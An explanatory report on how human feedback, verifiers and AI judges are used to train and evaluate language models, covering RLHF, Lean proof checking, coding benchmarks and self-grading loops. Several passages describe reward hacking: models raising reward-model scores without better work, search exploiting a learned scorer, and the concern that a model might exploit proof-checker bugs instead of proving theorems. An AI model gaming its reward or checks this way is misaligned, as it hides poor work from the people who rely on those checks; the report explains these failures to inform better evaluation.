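# The sustainability of human feedback and evaluation for training AI models

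## What evaluators do in model training

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons, corrections, sample answers and grading criteria that people supply to teach an AI model what counts as good work. The companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, spend heavily on this feedback and also rely on people to evaluate finished models. This arrangement may not last, because people mostly learn to judge work by doing it, and AI models now do a growing share of the work.

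An evaluator is anything that judges whether an output is good. It may be a person, a verifier (a program that applies a fixed mechanical check), or an AI judge (a model that grades its own output or another model's). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on models that help improve themselves, and concluded that every such scheme depends on the claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement.

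### Where judgement enters

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection, most of it from the internet. Nobody grades its answers at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows the effect with one of Meta's models. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" straight after pretraining, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. A model that had been through the later stages gave only the name and the dates of the presidency.

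Developers call those later stages of training post-training. Judgement first enters through example answers. Someone writes a good response to a request, and the model is trained to produce similar ones. Writing these answers takes judgement, as does choosing which to include. People no longer do much of the writing. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

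The next task is comparison, in which an evaluator sees two or more responses to the same request and picks the best one. Developers like comparisons because, as Lambert observes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But the chosen answer is only the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. AI judges now also make many of these comparisons, though the leading companies do not disclose what share.

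When a request has no single right answer but has separable requirements, developers use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles (informative, engaging language). An AI judge usually applies the rubric, and the resulting score becomes the reward, the number that training is meant to raise. Where a program can check the answer, developers instead test whether the code runs or the final figure matches the correct one.

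The last form is the evaluation that decides whether a model is released. Developers run the candidate model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also ask people to rate its answers, and may give users two versions and count which one they prefer. People tend to keep this role even when they no longer perform the others. In nearly all the work Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement, while humans audit the outcome and control deployment.

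Recent training recipes require all this work in more places. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain, then merge the specialists' skills into a single model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Each specialist needs a source of reward that is sound in its own domain.

### RLHF step by step

The standard method for training a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known early account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from an older model, GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to choose them, and trained the model in three steps.

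First, the contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model), some from customers and some from the contractors themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 on these answers.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so this was an efficient way to gather comparisons. The team used the pairs to train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. A reward model is a language model altered to output a single score for a response instead of more text.

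The link between scores and preferences is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and the probability is 1/1.30, or about 77%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same result.

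Training then compares the prediction with the person's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, and training narrows the gap by more than three times as much. This larger correction is sensible when the reward model was wrong. But when the reward model was right and a tired or unqualified evaluator clicked on the worse answer, the bad label moves the scores further than a good label would have.

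The third step uses no new human labels. The model answers prompts from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty reduces the reward as the model drifts away from its step-one version. Without this penalty, the model tends to find answers that read badly despite scoring well. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the work the reward was meant to measure.

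The method worked. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Training relies on the contractors' rankings to judge every answer the model produces in step three, including answers unlike any they saw. Those rankings were somewhat noisy. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time.

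Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a verifier. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it receives a reward of 1 for a final answer of 77 and 0 for any other. People use their judgement to choose the problems and design the check, but they don't have to compare the answers.

### Training on judgements and measuring with them

A judgement can serve as feedback, which is used to change the model, or as evaluation, which is used to measure how good the model is. The same person may supply both in the same way, but the two uses can call for different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the team really cared about.

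When feedback rewards the wrong behavior, the model learns that behavior. Early RLHF systems became wordier this way, as training made their answers longer on average for only marginal gains in the preference rankings. The effect carries into the next round of feedback because developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers from the current model or a closely related one. If every answer the evaluator sees is too long, developers learn little from the evaluator's choice about whether a short one would have been better.

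An evaluation error doesn't change the model itself, but it can lead developers to keep a change that didn't help, drop one that did, or stop collecting feedback in an area where the model is still weak. Such errors are easy to make. The Tülu 3 paper reports that popular training sets contained questions from well-known benchmarks, so a model could score well because it had already seen the questions. The paper on Olmo 3, another open model, reports that most of its scores varied with a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points even when the test was unchanged, so a one-point gain may be noise.

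In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that unreliable feedback, or criteria that do not match the real objective, can steer improvement off course, and that the errors accumulate over repeated rounds. They add that a fixed evaluation method may become less informative as the system improves. For example, a benchmark cannot distinguish between candidates that all score 98%.

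Using the same people to train and evaluate a model is risky because a blind spot that shaped the training will also shape the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring a second group of contractors who had supplied no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This suggests that the preference did not depend on the quirks of individual contractors, but it is weaker evidence against blind spots the two groups may have shared, since both came through the same vendors.

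Sound evaluation in a field such as mental health requires qualified people, but having them may not be enough. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different but coherent clinical philosophies, not simply from carelessness.

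### Al-Dahle's dilemma

In May 2026, Ahmad Al-Dahle argued in an essay for VentureBeat that this supply is cause for worry. Before becoming Airbnb's chief technology officer in January, he led generative AI at Meta and the team behind its Llama models, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026).

Al-Dahle argues that for AI to keep improving at knowledge work (law, medicine, engineering, research), either models must be able to improve reliably on their own, or there must be people who can catch their errors and explain what better work would look like. Al-Dahle thinks that models cannot yet improve reliably on their own. The supply of people who can evaluate them is in danger because companies are first automating the tasks on which beginners used to acquire their judgement, such as document review and first-pass research. Each firm that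 hires fewer juniors may be acting sensibly, but together these decisions can leave the profession without seniors, even if no one intends it.

Al-Dahle allows that researchers may yet find a way to do without human judgement, and does not argue for slowing development. The essay asks for as much rigour and investment in human evaluation as in the models' abilities. It is short and cites no studies, but it makes several claims that evidence can test:

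- Hiring of new graduates at major technology companies has fallen by half since 2019.
- Automation reached entry-level work first, and as a result the next generation is not building up the judgement that a good evaluator needs.
- Self-improvement succeeded in the board game Go because the rules never change and every game ends in a clear win or loss. Knowledge work has neither property, so models cannot improve at it without people in the chain.
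- A rubric captures only what its author knew to measure. A model trained hard against one becomes good at satisfying the rubric, which is not the same as being right.
- Once organisations no longer need mathematicians or software architects for daily work, fewer people will enter those fields, and the fields will lose their capacity for new ideas.
- The loss will go unnoticed, because models trained on the experts' past work will keep doing well on benchmarks for another decade.
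- The industry has invested enormously in self-improvement and gives almost no thought to its future evaluators.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For instance, graduate hiring could have halved for reasons unrelated to AI, and the point about rubrics would still hold. Models might also learn to improve on their own in some kinds of knowledge work but not others, which would only partly solve the problem.

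### Three ways the supply could fail

"Running out of evaluators" can refer to several problems that call for different remedies. Suppose a firm employs ten reviewers, each of whom catches eight in ten serious errors in a model's work.

Experts may become too scarce. If five of the firm's ten experts retire and no juniors are ready to replace them, the firm can check only half as much, even though the remaining five are as good as ever. Al-Dahle is mainly concerned with this failure, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the "Missing Junior Loop". The paper also describes a second pressure on numbers, the "Codifier's Curse". Whenever experts check a model's output, their labels put part of their tacit knowledge into a form that a machine can learn from, so they help to automate their own jobs. On this account, paying experts for feedback depletes the supply of experts unless somebody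 also pays for the practice that trains new ones. AI judges are the obvious stopgap, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that a judge built much like the model it grades will tend to make the same mistakes and therefore fail to catch them.

Alternatively, the experts may stay but lose their skill. Suppose all ten reviewers remain at the firm, but after some years of approving work that software has already checked, each catches only half the errors. The firm's staffing figures would not show this decline. To detect it, the firm would have to plant known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers find. Hiring more reviewers would not help much if they spent their days the same way, because they too would lack practice at finding errors unaided.

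Or the models may surpass the experts. In this case, all ten reviewers are as skilled as before and still catch eight in ten of the errors they know, but the new model makes few of those errors. It mostly makes subtler ones, and the reviewers catch only two in ten of them. Testing the reviewers on last year's errors would not reveal the problem, and ten more reviewers of the same ability would mostly miss the same errors. If judging an answer is easier than producing one, which is the assumption behind collecting comparisons, people can still usefully grade a model that does better work than they could, up to a point. That point probably differs a good deal between a proof that a reader can check line by line and a medical recommendation whose results take years to appear.

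## Which tasks can be checked without human judgement

Experts' time is best spent on judgements that nothing else can make reliably. A single task often mixes these with work that software can check, so developers have to examine the parts of each task separately. In a tax return, for example, software can confirm that the figures add up and match the bank records, but deciding whether the client's spare room counts as an office takes someone who knows the rules and can ask about the room.

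### Sorting tasks by the best available check

Chen and colleagues rank the possible checks by how far a developer can trust them. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, rank highest because they accept only what follows from fixed rules of logic. Running the work ranks second, as when a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the right answer. Tests are reliable for the cases they include, but a program can pass them all and still fail on another case. AI judges and reward models rank lower. They can score almost anything, but only as well as their competence allows, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. The model's own confidence ranks last because it is the easiest signal to game, though it is also very easy to collect. Checks lower in the ranking apply to more tasks, from the few that suit a proof checker to the unlimited range on which a model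 can report its confidence.

Across the papers in the survey, models improved most where the check ranked high. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring it in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They counted 55 cases, across 22 fields, in which a system improved itself against an automatic signal, and graded each field by what it takes to check practical work there. In the easiest fields, a program can run tests or match a known answer. The next grades, in increasing order of difficulty, require running a simulation, reproducing a reported result, and carrying out a procedure with an instrument. In the hardest fields, an expert applies a rubric without a correct answer to compare with.

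All but two of the 55 cases fell in the first three grades. A field's grade predicted its number of cases even after Tan and colleagues allowed for how well models already knew the subject. But the count covers only what researchers chose to build, and they start where checking is easy, so it is not evidence that such cases can't be built in the other fields.

A weak check does more damage the harder a model searches for something that will pass it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for a simple case, in which a model produces $N$ candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, with correlation $\rho$ between them, then on average

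$$\text{quality of the chosen answer} = \rho \times \text{highest score among the } N$$

where both sides count standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16 candidates scores about 1.77 on average. A perfect check ($\rho = 1$) turns all of that into quality. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 delivers only 0.88, and would need nearly 3,000 candidates to reach 1.77. Real AI judges follow the formula loosely. One whose scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with quality still captured 74% of a perfect check's value with 32 candidates, because it was good at picking out the top answers.

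Selecting from more candidates can also make results worse. Reddy M and Karmakar used a computer to search for four-instruction programs that would reproduce eight known results. When they chose among 2,048 candidates by running them, the winner matched 83% of the results on average, compared with 8% for a program picked at random. When they chose with a learned scorer that based its scores only on which instructions a program contained, the winners' accuracy peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% by 2,048, while their scores kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing, so the amount of harm depends on the task.

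In practice, then, the sorting goes like this:

1. List what a good result must get right, one requirement at a time.
2. For each requirement, start at the top of the ranking and take the first check that someone could actually build.
3. Write down how long the true outcome takes to appear, which bad work the check would accept and which good work it would reject.
4. Give experts the requirements that remain, and have them audit the checks.

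A model's confidence can help decide which outputs an expert should look at first. It should not settle a requirement by itself.

### How self-play mastered Go

Go ranks near the top because its rules determine who has won. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind used the results of games to train AlphaGo Zero without any record of human play, and the program's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi the same way.

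The program starts with an untrained neural network. For each position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move and estimates which side will win. Before moving, the program searches through the more likely continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the game ends, then applies the rules to find the winner. Training then adjusts the network to bring its first guesses closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. Each improvement to the network improves the next search. As Reddy M and Karmakar point out, the rules served as a perfect verifier, and self-play alone was enough to surpass human skill.

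The method needs fixed rules so that the program can simulate any continuation exactly and what it learns in the first game still holds in the last. The outcome of each game must also be certain, because a program that plays against itself for millions of games would find any flaw in the scoring. Finally, the outcome must come soon, because one win is very little evidence about any single move, and the network needs a great many finished games to learn which moves helped.

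Al-Dahle's essay in VentureBeat contrasts Go with professional work, where rules change and feedback can be slow. Legislators pass new laws, a legal strategy from 2022 may fail after courts change their interpretation, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. The contrast is fair, but the essay is off in crediting self-play with Move 37, which startled professionals in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The original AlphaGo, which played the move, had studied human games before it played against itself.

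### What Lean checked in 2026

Mathematics has the same useful properties as Go once a proof is written in a language that a computer can check. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. Its core component, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

For years, the obstacle to checking mathematical proofs by computer was the labour of translating them into a formal language. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

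On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the year's best-known result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from the standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, released without an explanatory paper.

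One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of volunteers compiled the 17 million lines of code on their own machines, without reading them all, and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was identical to the official statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

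The number of checkers matters because a proof checker is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs discovered in Lean's kernel and rival checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a hard proof might look for such a bug instead, which would be reward hacking at the top of the ranking. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless told to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was used on the Riemann proof.

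People had checked that the formal statement meant what Riemann meant, which none of these programs could do. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and any $n \geq 3$. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This error would come to light because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the theorem easier than intended could pass every check.

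Sometimes the formal theorem covers less than the paper's theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the main theorem at all, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the accepted theorem doesn't cover.

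Reading a formal statement takes much less time than reading a proof, but some statements require much more reading than others. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses definitions that Mathlib already had. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean this year, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A mathematics programme that relies on proof checkers therefore still needs people who know a subject well enough to spot a wrong definition.

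It also needs people who want to understand the result. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports repeating the checks and finding no errors. Rubinstein has also been writing a readable guide to the argument with the help of three AI models. The second draft was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps as assumptions.

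A proof checker cannot determine which theorems are worth proving. Chen and colleagues leave this choice out of their ranking because every check on the list takes the question as given. A system with a flawless verifier may therefore work very well on a problem it should drop. They consider the narrower task of judging someone else's proposal testable, and cite a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic.

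### What tests miss in code

Programmers check software with tests because they have no single agreed statement that defines success, as mathematicians have with the Riemann hypothesis. These tests can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

In SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for AI coding, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source project and must change the code to fix the problem. The changed code must pass two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes. The first set fails on the old code, so passing it shows that the problem is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code, so passing it again shows that the change broke nothing else. OpenAI made this version because tests in the original benchmark were often too specific, and some had nothing to do with the problem.

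The repair was incomplete. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company audited problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. Even an excellent programmer working honestly might therefore have been unable to score above the mid-eighties. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

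Faults like these do more harm in training than in a benchmark. Suppose a test requires a function name that isn't in the problem report. A benchmark with this test understates the model's ability by one problem, but in training, good solutions get no reward unless the model happens to guess the name.

Tests also pass work that a project would reject. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 changes written by AI. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would reject many of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. They could reject a change because it didn't work, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, and tests are designed to catch only the first two faults.

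Cognition built the benchmark described in *Introducing FrontierCode* to test whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They combined tests with rubrics that define what is acceptable in their own project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading covers whether the change works, breaks nothing else, is tidy and follows the project's conventions. Cognition kept the same standard for FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, so the benchmark still has plenty of room to tell models apart.

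Once the maintainers have written their criteria, software can grade any number of attempts. But the supply of human judgement still matters. Preparing a hundred tasks at 40 hours each takes 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work by someone who knows the project well, and those tasks will eventually become too easy for models, as earlier ones did.

More training against the same check won't fill the gaps in that check. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows this with a simple program that repairs other programs. When the verifier returned an example of what had gone wrong, the repair program needed about 10 attempts on average instead of 1,094, but it could solve the same 2,187 problems with or without the examples. Which problems it could solve depended on which parts of the code Lu allowed it to edit. With narrower permissions, it could solve only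 81.

### A proof, a code change, a contract clause and a diagnosis

The table applies the sorting procedure to four tasks. The clause limits how much a supplier must pay if its product fails, and the diagnosis is whether a spot on a lung scan is cancer.

| Task | Best available check | Time until the outcome is clear | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a known conjecture | Proof checkers, after an expert has read the formal statement | Minutes to about a day | Whether the theorem matters, and why it is true |
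| Code change | The project's tests, then a maintainer's rubric | Minutes for the tests, months for faults that show up in use | Cases with no test, and whether the code will be easy to change later |
| Contract clause | Software for defined terms and cross-references, then an AI judge with a lawyer's rubric | Years, and usually never | Whether a court would enforce it, and situations the lawyer didn't foresee |
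| Diagnosis | Comparison with a biopsy or later scans | Days for a biopsy, up to years for later scans | Patients who had no follow-up, and whether the finding helped the patient |

Whether a patient has cancer is a matter of fact, and doctors often find out eventually. A hospital that keeps good records can use those results to check a model's earlier readings of scans without asking a radiologist to grade them. The main danger is a biased sample. Doctors take biopsies from the patients who worry them most, so checking a model only against biopsies would overstate or understate its accuracy on everyone else.

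Most contracts never reach a court, so most clauses are never tested. When a contract does, the result depends not only on the wording but also on the judge, the lawyers and what the other side could afford. Ten years without a dispute may mean that the clause was well drafted or that nothing went wrong with the product. An expert's opinion is the best evidence of whether a clause is good, and a training programme should expect to keep paying for it.

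### Whether professional work can ever be checked automatically

The claim that models can't improve without people in the chain doesn't hold for all professional work. In research mathematics, for example, proof checkers now settle whether results are correct. Parts of other professions can also be checked automatically. Tan and colleagues found two exceptions outside the easier grades, one of which was a system in law that improved at the narrow task of classifying charges.

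The claim is fairly accurate today for whole jobs in law and medicine. Tan and colleagues put law, clinical decisions, economics, history and philosophy in the hardest grade. Models score between about 68% and 81% on knowledge questions in these fields, much as they do in fields where self-improvement has worked, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be holding them back. The count of self-improving systems more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 additions was in a field that needs an instrument or an expert's rubric.

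Reddy M and Karmakar reply that real events can replace human graders. Under their proposal, a model would state its reasoning as specific predictions and be rewarded according to what then happened. They tested part of this idea on programming tasks. When they trained a model against a fixed reward model, its scores rose while its performance on the real tests fell by 90%. In a second run, they kept updating the reward model with a small stream of real test results, equal to 10%, and the trained model performed six times as well on the real tests as the first. The same number of updates from an AI judge helped less. A modest supply of real outcomes can thus keep a learned reward model reliable, which would suit a hospital that confirms only some of its diagnoses.

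Those test results came back at once, but a patient's outcome may not be known for five years. By then the hospital may have new scanners and treatments, and the training programme will have produced many newer models. Reddy M and Karmakar propose using a second model to predict the outcome now, then correcting that model when the real outcome is known. They haven't tried this at the scale of real training. Their approach also requires someone to turn a professional opinion into a prediction that events can prove wrong, and they don't think anyone has solved this for claims such as "this drug target is promising".

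Simulated workplaces avoid the delay by replacing the real outcome with a simulated one. Developers build a copy of an office, with email, files, accounting software and customers played by other models, and a program checks the result when the model has finished. For example, if the task is to close a month's accounts, the developers might plant a duplicate invoice. The program can check within seconds whether the ledger balances and whether the model paid the supplier twice. The model can then repeat the task thousands of times, which a real finance department would not allow.

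Such a simulation restores the conditions that made Go learnable, but its builders write the rules. Whether the model's skill carries over to a real office depends on how well they understand the job. For example, a good accountant might ask why a supplier sent a duplicate invoice, since the answer could be fraud. If the builders gave no credit for asking, the model learns to just delete the duplicate. Accountants would have to help design the simulation and revise it whenever the tax rules change, but each hour of their work could then be used in thousands of training attempts.

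## How far a model can improve on its own judgements

Proof checkers and simulated offices both need someone to build the check. Letting the model grade its own work would be cheaper. In closed-loop training, developers give the model problems without answers, and it grades all its own attempts, with no judgements from a person, verifier or other model.

### The closed loop step by step

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a Google study from June 2026, used a simple version of the loop:

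1. The model writes eight answers to each problem.
2. The same model, now prompted to act as a critic, marks each answer correct or incorrect. It does this 16 times per answer because a single verdict is unreliable.
3. An answer counts as good if at least 60% of its verdicts are "correct", and as bad if at least 60% are "incorrect". The program discards the rest.
4. The program pairs good answers with bad answers to the same problem.
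5. Training makes the good answer in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely.
6. The updated model can then go through the steps again.

Step five trains the model with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities and so needs no separate reward model.

This loop receives no outside information about the right answers, but it can still work because judging an answer may be easier than producing one. The Knights and Knaves puzzles in the Google study are an example. Everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible solutions, but checking one takes only a single pass through the statements.

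In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the generation–verification gap is, in effect, how much a model's answers improve on average when the model filters them by its own judgement. Filtering helps only if the answers vary, because even a perfect judge can't pick a better answer when they are all the same.

A model that judges its own answers fairly well may still gain little from doing so if few of them are right. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 30 out of 100 answers are right, it accepts 24 of those and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so 53% of the accepted answers are right. If only 8 are right, it accepts about 6 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so 19% of the accepted answers are right.

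The training pairs also get worse. If the program matches accepted answers with rejected ones at random, 48% of the pairs in the first case contain an accepted right answer and a rejected wrong one. In the second case only 18% do, and most of the others contain two wrong answers.

The smallest model in the Google study, Gemma 3 1B, was in a worse position. It solved about 8% of the test puzzles, and in a sample of 100 answers it accepted 32% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the accepted answers are hardly more accurate than the full set. Training on them raised its score by 0.6 points.

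### The Knights and Knaves experiment

Qi and colleagues trained models mainly on puzzles with two or three people, then tested them on puzzles with up to eight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so they could also train the same models with true answers and compare the results. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Before training | Own judgements, one round | Own judgements, best method | True answers, one round |
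|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

For the Gemma models, the results from their own judgements use whichever confidence threshold worked best. A developer without true answers couldn't know in advance which threshold that would be. The other three that Qi and colleagues tried left the 1B model worse than before.

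Gemma 3 4B gained almost ten points from one round of training on its own judgements. More elaborate methods added a little. The model reached 42.2% by revising its answers in response to its own criticism, 44.1% after three rounds of training, and 44.8% by moving on to puzzles with four or five people. A second stage on the larger puzzles did better with true answers, taking the model to 53.3%.

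Gemma 3 12B gained almost as much from training on its own judgements (5.3 points) as from training on true answers (6.1 points), and the difference was within the variation between test runs. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, it scored 27.5% after training on its own judgements and 27.0% after training on true answers. To learn from its own judgements, the model criticised its answer, rewrote it, and trained on cases where it had rejected the old version and accepted the new one. However, the 53.6% it scored with true answers came from a single round of training. The 4B model gained another 6.7 points from a second stage, so the 12B model might also have improved further.

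Revision helps only if a model corrects more answers than it spoils. In a sample of 100 answers, the 4B model's first revision corrected 27 and spoiled 12. The 1B model corrected and spoiled similar numbers of answers. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen2.5 7B gained much less from its own judgements than the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

The gains came mostly from puzzles that the models could already solve some of the time. Three rounds of training raised Gemma 3 4B's score on a single attempt from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved when given 32 attempts at each rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Researchers call this sharpening. The model gives its best answers more often, but can solve few problems that it could not solve before.

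For a developer with a limited budget for expert answers, the most useful result is that the 4B model did just as well when it had true answers only for the harder puzzles. It scored 53.3% after training on its own judgements of the easy puzzles and then on true answers to the harder ones, the same as with true answers in both stages. With true answers first and its own judgements second, it scored at most 48.0%.

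The same loop helped less on ordinary mathematics. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard set of problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but did not improve on grade-school arithmetic. Many of the training questions, such as proofs, had no answer that a program could check. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell a plausible wrong solution from a right one, though they haven't ruled out other causes.

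We can't infer from these small models how large the gap is for frontier models, the most capable of the day, which are much better at both solving and judging. The 12B result is a reason to expect a smaller gap, but the trend could level off. Puzzles are also unusual because the question contains everything needed to check the answer. Judging a contract clause requires knowledge of how courts treat such clauses, which a model won't gain by getting better at logic.

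### Stronger results without human labels

The evidence closest to frontier scale comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). In its method, a pretrained model labels a set of examples so that each label is predictable from the rest and no labels contradict one another, as they would if two different totals for the same sum were both marked correct. Training on these labels worked as well as training on true labels for grade-school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart.

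In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) improved models' coding without using a judge. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without running or checking them. Qwen3 30B's score on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and all six models they tried improved.

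Surprisingly, a model can learn from its own unchecked work, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how models write code. At some points several continuations are reasonable, such as a loop or a recursive function, while at others only one is right. They changed how randomly the model chose its words and excluded the least likely ones. Training on the results made wrong continuations rarer while keeping the variety of approaches. Changing the randomness without training only moved the score between 41.3% and 43.5%. Training raised the score even more when the model had five attempts per problem, from 53.5% to 71.6%.

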